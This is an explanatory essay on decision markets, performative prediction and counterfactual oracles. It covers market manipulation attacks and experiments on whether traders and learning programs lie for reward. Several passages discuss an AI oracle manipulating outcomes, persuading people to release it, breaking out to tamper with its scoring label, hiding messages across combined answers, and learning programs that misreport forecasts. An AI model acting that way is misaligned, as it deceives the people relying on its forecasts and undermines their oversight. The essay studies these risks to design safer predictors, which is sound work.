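In a decision market that refunds bets on rejected options, a trader can escape a bad bet by getting the principal to reject the option. Suppose a trader bought 10,000 tickets on project B at 80 cents, each paying $1 if the foundation funds B and it succeeds. Bad news has since lowered B's price to 60 cents, which is still above project A's price of 55 cents. If both prices are now correct and the foundation funds B, the trader expects to lose $2,000.

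Just before the market closes, the trader buys 20,000 tickets on A at an average of 58 cents, which pushes A's price above B's. A has a 0.55 chance of success, so the trader overpays by 3 cents per ticket, or $600 in all. The foundation funds A instead of B, which has a 0.6 chance of success, and refunds the bets on B. This leaves the trader $1,400 better off than without the purchase.

Using the average price over the last day would make this harder, because a purchase in the last 15 minutes would affect only about 1% of the average. To win, the trader would have to keep A's price up for much longer, while others had time to sell. Weighted tickets that give no refunds would remove the motive, because the trader's expected loss on B would be the same whichever project the foundation chose.

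Refunds also protect people who manipulate a market to get their own proposals approved. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on the Ethereum Research forum, examines organisations that issue a tradable token and use its price to decide what to do. A proposal passes if the token trades at least 2% higher in the market conditional on approval than in the market conditional on rejection.

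In one of its examples, a proposer asks for $1 million for consulting work that the organisation doesn't need. The token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed, so the proposer has to hold the price conditional on passing at $1.02 and overpay by 4 cents for every token that others sell. If they sell 10 million tokens, the attack costs $400,000 and brings in $1 million. If the proposal fails, the market cancels the purchases, and the proposer loses only the submission cost. If that cost is $10,000, the attack would be worth trying even with a 2% chance of success.

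Other traders could stop the attack by selling more than 25 million tokens, but the post gives reasons why they may not. Someone who thinks the proposal is slightly harmful may still prefer to keep the token. The proposer can also withhold details so that selling looks risky. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that a vague proposal is bad. Selling a million tokens would earn $26,000 if the proposal is bad and lose $60,000 if it is good. The sceptic therefore expects to lose $8,400 by selling and stays out of the market.

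A proposer can also make rejection look worse. In another example, a firm that supplies trading services asks for a $500,000 grant for work worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw its services if refused. Approval would lower the token's value to $0.99, but the threat lowers its value after rejection to $0.965. The proposal passes without anyone manipulating prices. If the threat works, nobody finds out whether the firm would have carried it out.

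One commenter replies that traders would punish such proposals more heavily than these numbers imply. Approval would show that the organisation was easy to exploit, so the commenter would discount the token by 5–10% for a proposal that took only 1–2% of its value. That discount could defeat some threats, but a later reply notes that it would not stop every attempt to buy approval, because many holders value their tokens well above the market price and would keep them anyway.

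The post recommends making bets count only in randomly chosen cases to prevent selection bias. But this makes manipulation cheaper, as in the example of the bad contractor who props up its own price. If a coin toss decided the proposal in 5% of cases, and bets counted only in those cases, the expected cost of the $400,000 attack would fall to $10,000.

According to the post, no known design stops all these attacks without trusted reviewers who can reject vague or threatening proposals before trading begins, but those reviewers could approve their own harmful proposals and block proposals from others.

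## Does hiding the answer remove the reward for changing the outcome?

A predictor can change how a project turns out, because people may read its forecast and act on it. Most research on such performative predictions treats them as a technical problem. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), researchers look for algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about. But a predictor can also do well by making the world easier to predict, whether or not that helps anyone.

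The counterfactual oracle is scored only on answers that nobody reads, which removes the reward for changing the outcome. But the forecasts people do read then describe what would happen if nobody had read them.

### Forecasts that change what they describe

In an example from Hudson, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the real chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast for these patients can stay accurate once the doctors have read it.

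| Forecast | Extra care | Real chance of death | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | −0.58 |
| 70% | No | 90% | −0.13 |
| Just above 70% | Yes | 20% | −0.41 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | −0.65 |

The best report is exactly 70%, the highest forecast that does not trigger extra care. Without that care, the patients have a 90% chance of dying. Ordinary training would not settle on any answer, because each correction would push the forecast back across the threshold.

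The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. Boeken and colleagues show that each question then has a correct answer, as long as the forecast affects the patient only through the choice of care. But the predictor can now influence that choice. It does best by reporting 90% without extra care and a higher figure with it. The doctors then withhold the care, and the predictor's expected score is −0.09 instead of −0.16.

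The same incentive exists when an accurate forecast is possible. Let f(r) be the real chance of the outcome after people have read a forecast of r. The expected Brier score is

−(f(r) − r)² − f(r)(1 − f(r)).

The second term is the loss from uncertainty, which the predictor could not change when nobody reacted to its forecast. Now it depends on r. If f is smooth, setting the derivative to zero shows that any best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

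**r − f(r) = f′(r) × (r − ½),**

where f′(r) measures how much the real chance moves when the forecast moves slightly. The left-hand side is the error in the forecast. It can be zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or is exactly one half.

Suppose a project has a 0.7 chance of success if the published forecast is 0.7, and any other forecast moves the real chance a quarter of the way from 0.7 towards that forecast. An accurate report of 0.7 has an expected score of −0.21. Reporting 0.8 raises the real chance to 0.725 and the expected score to −0.205. The forecast is wrong by 0.075, but the predictor gains more by making success more likely than it loses through the error.

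No strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem in general. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a report a fixed point if it is still accurate after people react to it. They proved that for any strictly proper rule and any fixed point that gives every outcome some chance, people could react in a way that makes a different report score higher. This holds even if people react only mildly and no other fixed point exists. They also proved that if the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the highest-scoring report is almost never such a fixed point. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 random linear reactions, the distance between the highest-scoring report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

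For yes-or-no questions, the principal can make the error as small as it likes if it knows a limit on how strongly people react to the prediction. But the scoring rule must then penalize errors at some probabilities enormously more than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this approach fails when there are three or more outcomes.

Several forecasts may also be self-fulfilling. In an example where a newspaper forecasts bank runs, a published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would make itself true. The 10% and 90% forecasts both score −0.09, so the Brier score gives no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which would probably save the bank. A short calculation shows that a forecast of 100% does better than either, scoring −0.054, because it raises the real chance of a run to 94.6%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even a purely predictive AI could in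 effect choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give.

### How the counterfactual oracle works

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, a random draw decides what happens to each answer after the oracle produces it. Usually the system gives the oracle a score of zero and shuts it down before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally the system erases the answer, except for one copy that an automatic system keeps and gives a strictly proper score once the outcome is known.

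The design depends on one condition. For a yes-or-no outcome Y, it is

P(Y | erasure, r) = P(Y | erasure) for every report r.

Once the system has erased the answer, the outcome has the same probability, p₀, whatever the answer was. Since the answer can't change p₀, the oracle is in the same position as the predictor in the foundation's lottery, and its best report is p₀ however rare erasure is. In Hudson's hospital, p₀ is 90%, so the oracle reports 90%. The doctors who read this forecast provide extra care, and their patients' chance of dying falls to 20%. The oracle would no longer gain by reporting 70%, because it isn't scored on patients whose forecasts the doctors read.

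Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads its answer protects against a more extreme kind of influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, and that some answer would persuade people to release the oracle and let it collect the largest possible reward. But people can read the answer only after the oracle has finished with a score of zero, and an answer that the system erases can't persuade anyone. This argument assumes that the oracle tries to maximize only its score for the current question, which training may not ensure.

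The question must also have an outcome that the automatic system can check without anyone having read the answer. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after the answer is erased.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, the first company earns 25, the second 24, and so on down to zero. If the public sees it, each company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone saw them, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published forecasts. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, it learned to predict 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct once published.

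The experiment confirms that the network learns to predict the outcome that occurs when nobody reads its answer. It was a weak test of manipulation because the network never received feedback on the answers that people read.

### Versions with no reward or no real erasure

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses causal diagrams to show the design as two alternating modes. In "read mode", the answer can affect the world, but the reward is always zero. In "reward mode", the reward depends on the world, but the answer can't affect the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) combines the two modes into one diagram, with an actual world and a copy in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the copy, so the system has no incentive to influence the actual world.

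The same idea can apply to a predictor that does not pursue a reward. Suppose a program reads a series of past observations and forecasts the next one. Each time its operators erase a forecast unread, they add a marker to the record. They can then ask the program for the most likely next observation given the record so far and an erasure marker, even when they intend to read the answer. They can also ask for a forecast without the marker. A large gap between the two forecasts would suggest that reading the forecast strongly affects the outcome.

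In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai adds practical details to the comparison between erased answers and training examples. The correct label for an erased answer must come from a process the oracle's output can't influence, though the people who produce the label may look at the question. The oracle also keeps learning while in use so it can adapt as the world changes.

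Dai builds on *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, in which Paul Christiano discusses two common problems with training a system once and then deploying it: the data go out of date, and some patterns in them turn out to be coincidences. Christiano proposes labeling a random sample of the live cases and continuing to train on those. As with the foundation's audits, the system must not be able to predict which cases will be sampled. It then has to treat erased and published questions alike, but its answers will not be equally accurate, because people react to the published answers.

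Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes an oracle whose answers nobody has to hide. It chooses each answer by planning in a model of the world where people always see a blank screen, then displays that answer in the real world. People always get an answer, but the oracle never observes what they do when the screen is blank. Holtman suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received an answer to a different question, since they learned no more about the present question from that answer than they would have from a blank screen. This works only if those occasions are similar enough to ones with a blank screen, and operators cannot check this directly without real erasures.

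### When the unread world is the right one to forecast

A counterfactual oracle is most useful for giving warnings. Suppose a city's hospitals have a 0.8 chance of running out of beds this winter if officials receive no forecast, and a 0.1 chance if a warning leads them to restrict gatherings. The oracle reports 0.8, the officials act, and the hospitals probably have enough beds. A forecast of 0.1 would have given the officials no reason to act.

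But the oracle's public record will look very inaccurate. Over ten such winters, the hospitals would run out of beds about once, although the forecasts implied eight times. Anyone checking the oracle's accuracy has to look at the winters in which the system erased the forecast, and those are rare.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example in which an accurate published forecast is not the one a patient needs. The patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat more intensively when the risk score is higher. A score of 30% could be accurate, because it would lead to a mild treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. A score of 50% would be wrong, because doctors would respond by lowering the risk, but it would tell them how much the patient needs treatment.

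When a forecast is erased, people still do whatever they would do without it. Suppose the city's officials react to a missing forecast by restricting gatherings as a precaution. The chance of a bed shortage after an erasure is then 0.1, so the oracle learns to report 0.1. Officials who read this are reassured and leave gatherings alone, and the hospitals fill up. The design therefore works as intended only if people respond to an erasure as they would have if they had never asked for a forecast.

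### When the reader needs a different forecast

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that once someone reads the answer, it no longer describes the world they are in. His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Giving a forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make it accurate, though 0.8 only precariously.

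Suppose the startup would have a 40% chance of success if nobody read a forecast. The counterfactual oracle reports 40%, some investors lose confidence when they read it, and the real chance falls to 20%. If the founder gives up a good job because of the forecast, she does so believing her chance of success is twice what it really is.

A chain of oracles can bring the forecast closer to what happens once people read it. The first oracle forecasts what will happen if nobody reads anything, the second forecasts what will happen if people read the first one's answer, and so on. For the company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the first three answers are 6, 7.8 and 8.88. If people read only the third, the company earns about 9.53, so the forecast is off by 0.65, compared with 1.8 if they read only the first. But the answers don't always converge, and in Hudson's hospital example they would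 alternate between 90% and 20% forever.

Heitzig would instead have the oracle report a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could come about if people adopted some part of it as their forecast and acted on it. The oracle must report the smallest such set, so it has no choice about what to report. If the oracle may report only intervals, and people's reactions meet a mild assumption, the interval runs from the unread chance to the forecast that a chain would eventually reach. For the founder, the interval is 0.1 to 0.4, because a chain that starts at 0.4 falls to 0.1.

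That interval includes the real chance of 0.2, but it doesn't show that a forecast of 0.9 would also have come true. Heitzig describes a variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast. He also notes that it is hard to reward honest sets of probabilities with a proper scoring rule, so the founder could not simply use them in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a predictor that estimates what would happen if people received a given answer. Separate software, rather than the predictor, then picks one of the self-fulfilling answers, using criteria that people can inspect. If no answer is self-fulfilling, the software can pick the one that comes closest to being accurate. In Hudson's hospital example, that would be 70%, the same answer a manipulative predictor would give. Accuracy is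 therefore not enough as a criterion, and Bengio and colleagues add a separate check that can block an answer if the predicted harm is too great.

### Leaks and other oracles

The oracle's honesty depends on hidden answers having no effect, so a leak can restore its incentive to change the outcome. Suppose the doctors in Hudson's hospital learn 10% of the forecasts meant to be hidden, and the hospital scores those forecasts anyway. A forecast above 70% now gets some of the scored patients extra care, which lowers the average chance of dying across all scored patients from 90% to 83%. The best forecast above 70% is therefore 83%, which scores −0.14. A forecast of 70% gets nobody extra care and scores −0.13, so it is the best forecast again. This happens once about 8% of the hidden forecasts leak.

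Leaks matter less if people react gradually. In the earlier example, a published forecast pulled a project's chance a quarter of the way towards itself, and the best report was 0.8. With only a 10% leak, the best report would be about 0.705, close to the honest 0.7. A very capable oracle is a harder case, because it might find an answer that strongly affects the few people who see it.

The automatic scoring system also has to read the answer, and critics doubt that it would be safe from a superintelligent oracle. Dai replies that the system can be extremely simple. It can hold the answer in protected memory until the correct label arrives, then measure the distance between two numbers. Such a system is much harder to manipulate than a person, though Dai concedes that the oracle might still try to break out and change the label itself. The mathematics doesn't rule out this kind of hardware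 tampering, just as it doesn't rule out tampering with the draw that decides on erasure.

A second oracle can cause a similar problem even if nothing leaks. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure, people must not ask another oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be predicting what happens when people read the second one's answer.

In their company example, two investment firms each have an oracle, and each firm independently hides its oracle's answers 1% of the time. When the first firm hides its answer, the public nearly always sees the second firm's forecast. If that forecast is 6, the company earns 7.8, so the first oracle learns to predict about 7.8. The second oracle then learns from cases in which the public sees 7.8, and raises its own forecast to about 8.8. The two forecasts keep rising until they reach about 10.4, close to the self-fulfilling forecast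 of 10.5.

Both oracles are honest, because each correctly predicts what happens when its own answer is hidden. If both firms used the same draw, they would hide both answers at once and the forecasts would return to 6. But competing firms would have to agree to go without forecasts at the same time, and each would profit from breaking the agreement.

The independence condition may also fail if the two oracles run the same program, because each could treat its own answer as evidence of the other's. An oracle that reasoned this way could favour an answer that made the company's profit more predictable, because the public would probably read the same answer from the other oracle.

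### Faithful predictions of harmful text

An oracle can also do harm by predicting correctly. Suppose researchers ask it to predict the text of the coming year's best AI safety paper. The oracle scores highest by predicting what somebody will write in the world where its answer stays hidden. If a hostile AI gains control in that world, it may write the paper itself to manipulate whoever reads the prediction.

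This attack requires an unusual motive, because the hostile AI would be writing in a world where nobody reads the prediction and would have to sacrifice something there to gain influence in a different world. Dai describes a simpler danger, in which a hostile agent takes over the scoring system and gives high scores to answers that benefit the agent. An oracle that foresaw this would have a reason to give such answers from the start. Questions that are settled within days leave less time for a takeover, and an answer that is a single probability has little room for a hidden message.

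Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, relies entirely on limiting the answers. People list answers they consider safe, such as the names of companies whose shares might do best next week, and the oracle may only choose from that list. They read every answer and score every outcome, so the oracle learns faster and can take on questions that make sense only if someone acts on the answer. For example, it could recommend a research project and be scored on how much better that project did than one chosen at random. But it can still pick an answer that makes itself true, so it suits questions for which announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. Using several such oracles together can also be dangerous. Two answers, each from a list of 32, can combine into any of 1,024 messages, and people may not have checked them all. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore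 recommend scoring each oracle before putting a question to the next.

### The cost of hiding answers

With a 1% chance of erasure, a counterfactual oracle learns from one answer in a hundred. If people asked about the 26 fictional companies at random, it would take about 100 erasures, or 10,000 questions, to erase at least one answer about every company. The oracle would give people poor answers for much of that time.

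Giving published answers a score of zero can slow learning further. A predictor that learns by trial and error may treat the zero as feedback, and since zero is the best possible Brier score, this may reward it for whatever it happened to say. A predictor that can work out its best answer in advance doesn't have this problem. Designers can avoid it by skipping the learning step whenever people read the answer. They can also train the predictor on past events first, since its answers can't affect what has already happened, and use erasures mainly to keep it up to date.

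Hospitals face a version of this trade-off when they update risk scores. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes how doctors treat patients with high scores, the treatment works, and a new score based on those patients then underestimates the danger. One remedy is a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Their outcomes show what happens when doctors have no score to act on, much as the outcomes after an oracle's answer is erased show what happens when nobody reads it.

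Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the holdout set get ordinary care, so doctors are more likely to miss those who need aspirin. But if the set is too small, the next score will be inaccurate for everyone else. Under their assumptions, if the set is the best size, total harm grows with the population to the power of two thirds, so a population a thousand times larger has about a hundred times the harm, or a tenth as much per person. They argue that refusing to hold anyone out can be the less ethical choice, because the errors then spread to the whole population.

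An epidemic warning is harder to withhold, because an erasure affects the whole city at once. Hiding one warning in a hundred at random would raise the average chance of a bed shortage only from 0.1 to 0.107. But in a winter when the warning was hidden, the chance would be 0.8, and the officials would know that they could open the machine and read the forecast.

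## Do people and learning programs exploit these incentives in experiments?

A predictor that could earn more by lying may not notice the opportunity, or may tell the truth anyway. To test what people do, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, paid online workers to trade on the contents of two urns. Each urn held 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black. An automated principal had the goal of drawing a black ball but no information about what the urns contained. Each participant knew the exact contents of both and could trade in two markets, one per urn, whose final prices served as forecasts of the chance of drawing a black ball. In most versions the principal then drew from one urn, the ball's colour settled that urn's market, and bets on the other urn were void.

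Suppose the better urn's price starts at 65 cents and the worse urn's at 60. An honest trader lowers the worse urn's price to 32 cents, but the principal then draws from the better urn, where the trader had only a 3-cent error to correct. If the trader also lowers the better urn's price to 31 cents, the principal draws from the worse urn and pays the trader for the 28-cent correction. On average, lying in this experiment paid about five times as much as honesty.

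### One trader, four rules

The researchers made manipulation easy for participants to discover. They turned away nearly half the recruits for failing a quiz on the rules, and the trading screen displayed the expected payout in each market. The remaining 398 people traded alone for eight rounds, each under one of four rules, and earned about $2.50 for 15 minutes' work.

| Principal's rule | Participants | Worse urn ended with the higher price | Principal drew from the worse urn |
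|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from both urns | 67 | 17.4% | – |
| Pick an urn at random, ignoring prices | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Favour the higher price, but not always follow it | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always follow the higher price | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

In rounds where traders could not profit from lying, the rule made no detectable difference to the prices. In rounds where they could, the errors in the two prices totaled about 35 cents when the principal drew from both urns, and nearly 6 cents more under either rule that used prices. People did exploit the incentive. Those whose prices influenced the choice made more trades away from the true value and earned more. Teschner and colleagues' regression implies that in rounds where lying could be profitable, the worse urn finished ahead about 27% of the time under the strict rule, against 19% when the principal drew from both, a difference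 of only about one round in 13.

Choosing partly at random did not reduce the lying, and the researchers count this as evidence against the theory. But the theorem of Chen and colleagues requires weighted payments as well as random choice, and the experiment's description mentions no weighting. Without weighting, some lie is profitable whenever the two markets offer different gains and the principal's probabilities move smoothly with the prices. This is because the expected loss from a small lie grows with the square of its size, while the gain from shifting the principal's probabilities grows in proportion to its size. Participants also did not know how likely the principal was to go against the prices. The result is therefore evidence against using random choice alone, but does not test random choice combined with weighted payments.

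The researchers also conclude that a principal does better by always following the prices, since under the partly random rule it drew from the worse urn 40.2% of the time. That figure reflects how random their rule was, as it implies that the principal picked the lower-priced urn in roughly a third of rounds. With the strict rule's prices, a principal that picked the lower-priced urn 1% of the time would have drawn from the worse urn in 22.4% of rounds, compared with 21.8% if it always followed the prices.

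### A second trader

In a second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, and most rounds lasted two minutes. If one trader pushed down the better urn's price, the other could profit by pushing it back up, unless the first trader acted in the last seconds. The researchers compared the strict rule with the random one and found no sign of manipulation. In rounds where traders could profit from lying, the combined price error was 0.6 cents lower under the strict rule.

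This is weak evidence because the standard error of that difference was 5 cents. The 95% range runs from about 10 cents lower to 9 cents higher, which includes the increase of nearly 6 cents that lone traders produced. The experiment is consistent with Teschner and colleagues' interpretation that a second trader eliminates manipulation, but also with the second trader making no difference.

Evidence from ordinary prediction markets suggests that traders correct false prices slowly. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly moved the prices in 817 markets and could still detect the effects 60 days later, though they had partly faded. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more trading or an outside source of probabilities. Traders in a decision market have even less reason to correct a price when doing so may void their own bet.

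The laboratory study *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets* (ElKashef, 2023) gave several traders private signals about the contents of urns instead of telling everyone the answer. The markets combined the signals, but how well they did so depended on whether the decision rule made honesty optimal. One possible reason for the contrast with the online experiment is that a trader who knows both urns can recognise a false price at once, while a trader with one signal may take it for somebody else's information.

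An AI system that is a principal's only forecaster is in the lone trader's position, because it can move every forecast as far as it likes and nobody trades after it. The small effect among people is weak evidence that a capable AI would also have a small effect, because much of what held people back was probably difficulty or habit. The researchers report that even they felt tempted to trade honestly in their own trial runs, because pushing a price towards its true value is so ingrained in traders. They also note that manipulation happens "at the margin, not on the average", meaning that a few skilled people can distort a price. Participants had eight rounds to learn, while a program may train on millions. However, the experiment provides no evidence about whether a trained AI would try to maximise its payments at all.

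### Programs that learn from their payments

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, replaced the people with simple learning programs. In a contextual bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly uses clues to choose the option likely to pay off, and sees the result of only that option. Here the options were two urns, and the decision-maker wanted to pick a "red" type, in which two-thirds of the balls were red, rather than a "blue" type, in which one-third were. Each program drew a ball from one of the urns, then revised the forecasts left by the program before it. It was paid according to how much its revision improved the logarithmic score, a strictly proper rule based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

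The programs were far simpler than a language model. Each had 12 adjustable numbers, which determined how much a red ball, a blue ball or an earlier forecast moved its forecasts. After each round, the program nudged these numbers in whatever direction seemed to raise its reward.

In the first set of simulations, the principal chose the urn with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and weighted the payments to account for these probabilities. Groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 programs all learned to report almost exactly what the evidence supported. Larger groups took no longer than smaller ones to bring their squared error below 0.005, which corresponds to being wrong by about five percentage points on each urn. But a single program that saw all the balls took longer the more balls it had to interpret. The principal found somewhat fewer red-type urns than an ideal decision-maker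 would have, because it chose the less promising urn 10% of the time.

When the principal instead always followed the higher forecast, a program working alone still learned to report honestly in most runs, but in others it learned to understate its forecast for the urn it had no information about. For example, suppose the initial forecasts are 0.5 for urn 1 and 0.7 for urn 2, and the program draws a red ball from urn 1. Its estimate for urn 1 rises to 0.67, but the principal would still choose urn 2, so the program would earn nothing for its information about urn 1. If it lowers its forecast for urn 2 to 0.66, the principal chooses urn 1 and the program's expected gain is 0.057.

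The programs learned this trick only for red balls. After a blue ball, the belief about urn 1 falls to 0.33, and a program that lowered its report for urn 2 below that would again gain 0.057. But if it lowered the report only to 0.5, the principal would still choose urn 2, and the program would expect to lose 0.082. A program that learns in small steps gets lower payments before it gets higher ones, so it moves back toward the honest report. The lie it misses is also much more harmful, since it would cut the principal's chance of a red-type urn from 0.7 to 0.33, while the lie it finds lowers that chance by only about three percentage points. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that methods which search more widely could find the best strategies, so the honesty of most of their programs is partly a result of weak learning.

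When three programs made forecasts under the same strict rule, the first learned to raise its forecasts for both urns. The other two brought the forecasts back down, and the final forecasts were about as accurate as under the random rule. The first program received by far the largest share of the payments.

Wang and Pfeiffer describe this as strategic overreporting, but an honest conditional forecast would also be high. Suppose each urn has a 0.5 chance of being the red type, and a later program draws one ball from either urn. If the ball is red, the principal picks that urn, which now has a 0.67 chance. If it is blue, the principal picks the other urn, which still has a 0.5 chance. On average, the chosen urn has a 0.58 chance of being the red type. The first program is rewarded only for its forecast of the chosen urn, so 0.58 is the correct forecast, even though 0.5 is correct for either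 urn regardless of which is chosen. This is selection bias, and the later programs could remove it because they had the information behind the choice. Hudson has also trained predictors in simulation, using competition instead of random choice to keep them honest.

### A market that chose which experiments to repeat

Holzmeister and colleagues ran a weighted decision market in November 2021 with much more realistic questions. Of the 26 studies it selected, 14 replicated, meaning that the replication found a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

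The prices were close to the results on average. They implied that 86.6% of the 12 highest-priced studies would replicate, and 83.3% did. For the 12 lowest-priced studies, they implied 29.6%, and 33.3% replicated. The prices' average Brier penalty was 0.188, compared with 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time and 0.202 for a survey the same people took beforehand. With only 26 results, the difference between the market and the survey could easily be due to chance. The correlation between prices and results is also uncertain, with a 95% range from 0.15 to 0.71.

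A single trader could have moved a price substantially. Each participant began with 100 tokens, worth $50, and Holzmeister and colleagues set the market so that spending ten of them would raise a price from 0.50 to about 0.55. By the same formula, spending all 100 would raise it to about 0.82. But an average of 65 people traded on each study, and participants had little reason to lie because payments were weighted and they had no announced stake in which studies the researchers repeated.

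### Futarchy with grants and tokens

Outside research, organisations that run on blockchains have begun to use markets to make decisions. Optimism, which governs a family of blockchain networks, held a trial from March to June 2025 in which forecasters chose five of 22 projects to receive 100,000 of its tokens each. The forecasters predicted how much each project would, over 84 days, increase the value of assets deposited on the networks if it received a grant. A committee called the Grants Council also chose five projects from the same list.

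According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 people made 5,898 trades after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. The market and the council agreed on two projects. Deposits in the market's selections grew by about $32.5 million more than in the council's, mainly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The market also picked the worst-performing project. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* treats whether the grants caused any of the growth as a separate question.

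The market's prices were very poor forecasts. They implied a total increase of about $239 million for the five winners, but one reply to the findings put the actual figure at about $31 million. The top-ranked project had a forecast of $59 million but stayed at zero, apparently because people were confused about which deposits would count. Since the market overestimated every project, selecting the projects with the highest forecasts cannot fully explain the errors.

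Optimism suggests several other explanations. Forecasters used play money, so they lost no real money when they were wrong. The market's starting level may have anchored their estimates, and some people may have traded to win grants for particular projects. The prizes may also have contributed. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) describes a formula that gave 75% of the weight to percentage profit and 25% to total profit, which favours people who make risky bets and get lucky. A small price change could have altered which projects won grants, since the projects ranked fifth and sixth both had forecasts of $41.2 million and only the fifth won a grant from the market. Nobody has separated the effect of manipulation from ordinary error.

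The comparison with the council is also disputed. Someone replying on behalf of a council member complained that the council had received little more than a list of names, and proposed random selection as a fairer benchmark. Optimism answered that the council had been free to run its usual, more thorough process.

Traders at MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, bet real money on proposals. Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* explains that they back a proposal if they think it will raise the price of the organisation's token and oppose it if they think it will lower the price. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* counts at least a dozen teams that have joined the system. The account of the best-known manipulation attempt comes from MetaDAO's promoters. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* describes a trader who wanted to buy $50,000 worth of tokens below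 the market price and spent $250,000 trying to push his proposal through, but failed.

It is hard to learn much from this case because the trader may have lost much less than $250,000 if the market refunded his trades, and a successful attempt might look like an ordinary popular proposal. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that the proposer keeps the whole gain from a bad proposal while all token holders share the loss, so no single holder has as much reason to fight it. Letting outsiders bet against the proposal brings in more opponents, but the risk of misjudging it still limits how much they will bet.

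### How rare were the triggers?

| Study | Who forecasts | How the trigger works | Weighted payments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teschner and colleagues, first experiment | One online worker | Higher price wins always, or about two-thirds of the time | None described | Some lying when it paid |
| Teschner and colleagues, second experiment | Two online workers | Higher price wins, or a random choice | None described | No detectable lying, but a wide margin of error |
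| Wang and Pfeiffer, random rule | 1 to 15 learning programs | Lower forecast wins 10% of the time | Yes | Accurate forecasts |
| Wang and Pfeiffer, strict rule | One or three learning programs | Higher forecast always wins | No | Some lying alone; inflated first forecasts in groups |
| Holzmeister and colleagues | 162 social scientists | Top 12, bottom 12 and 2 of the other 17 | Yes | Prices close to results on average |
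| Optimism | 430 volunteers with play money | Top five of 22 win grants | None described | Reasonable choices, very inflated forecasts |

None of these studies tested whether predictors exploit a very rare trigger. The smallest chance that any of them deliberately gave an option was 10%, in the simulations, followed by 2/17, or about 12%, in the replication market. Bailey's coin market had no random trigger. Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulated oracles had only a 1% chance of being scored, but they could not influence which answers counted. In the urn experiments and simulations, the only way to cheat was to misreport, since nobody could tamper with the draw or change the balls in an urn.

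The simulations would be the easiest to extend, since lowering the 10% chance to 1% would simply raise the weight on the less favoured urn from 10 to 100. The programs might still learn to report honestly, but more slowly, or they might settle on a strategy that scores well in the 99% of rounds when the favoured urn is chosen. Experiments with people would need a different format, because if each forecast in an eight-round session had a 1% chance of counting, 92% of participants would finish without having any forecast scored.

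## Can honest advice be rewarded without random choices?

In the urn simulations, weighted payments led learning programs to forecast accurately, but the principal had to choose the less promising urn 10% of the time. A hospital can't give one patient in ten the worse treatment to get honest forecasts. Researchers have proposed several payment rules that let the principal always choose the option that looks best.

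The impossibility results for a principal that doesn't choose at random concern a single predictor, whose payment depends on its forecasts and one outcome of the chosen option. Each proposed solution changes part of this setup. The principal can pay for good outcomes as well as accurate forecasts, make two predictors compete, collect many outcomes of the same choice, or ask about something it will observe whatever it chooses.

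### Paying for results

Suppose the foundation pays its predictor $1,000 if the funded project succeeds. Projects A and B from the earlier examples have success chances of 0.5 and 0.25, so the predictor's expected payment is $500 if the foundation funds A and $250 if it funds B. This rewards the predictor for getting A funded, but not for reporting exactly 0.5, because reporting 0.9 for A would lead to the same choice and the same expected payment.

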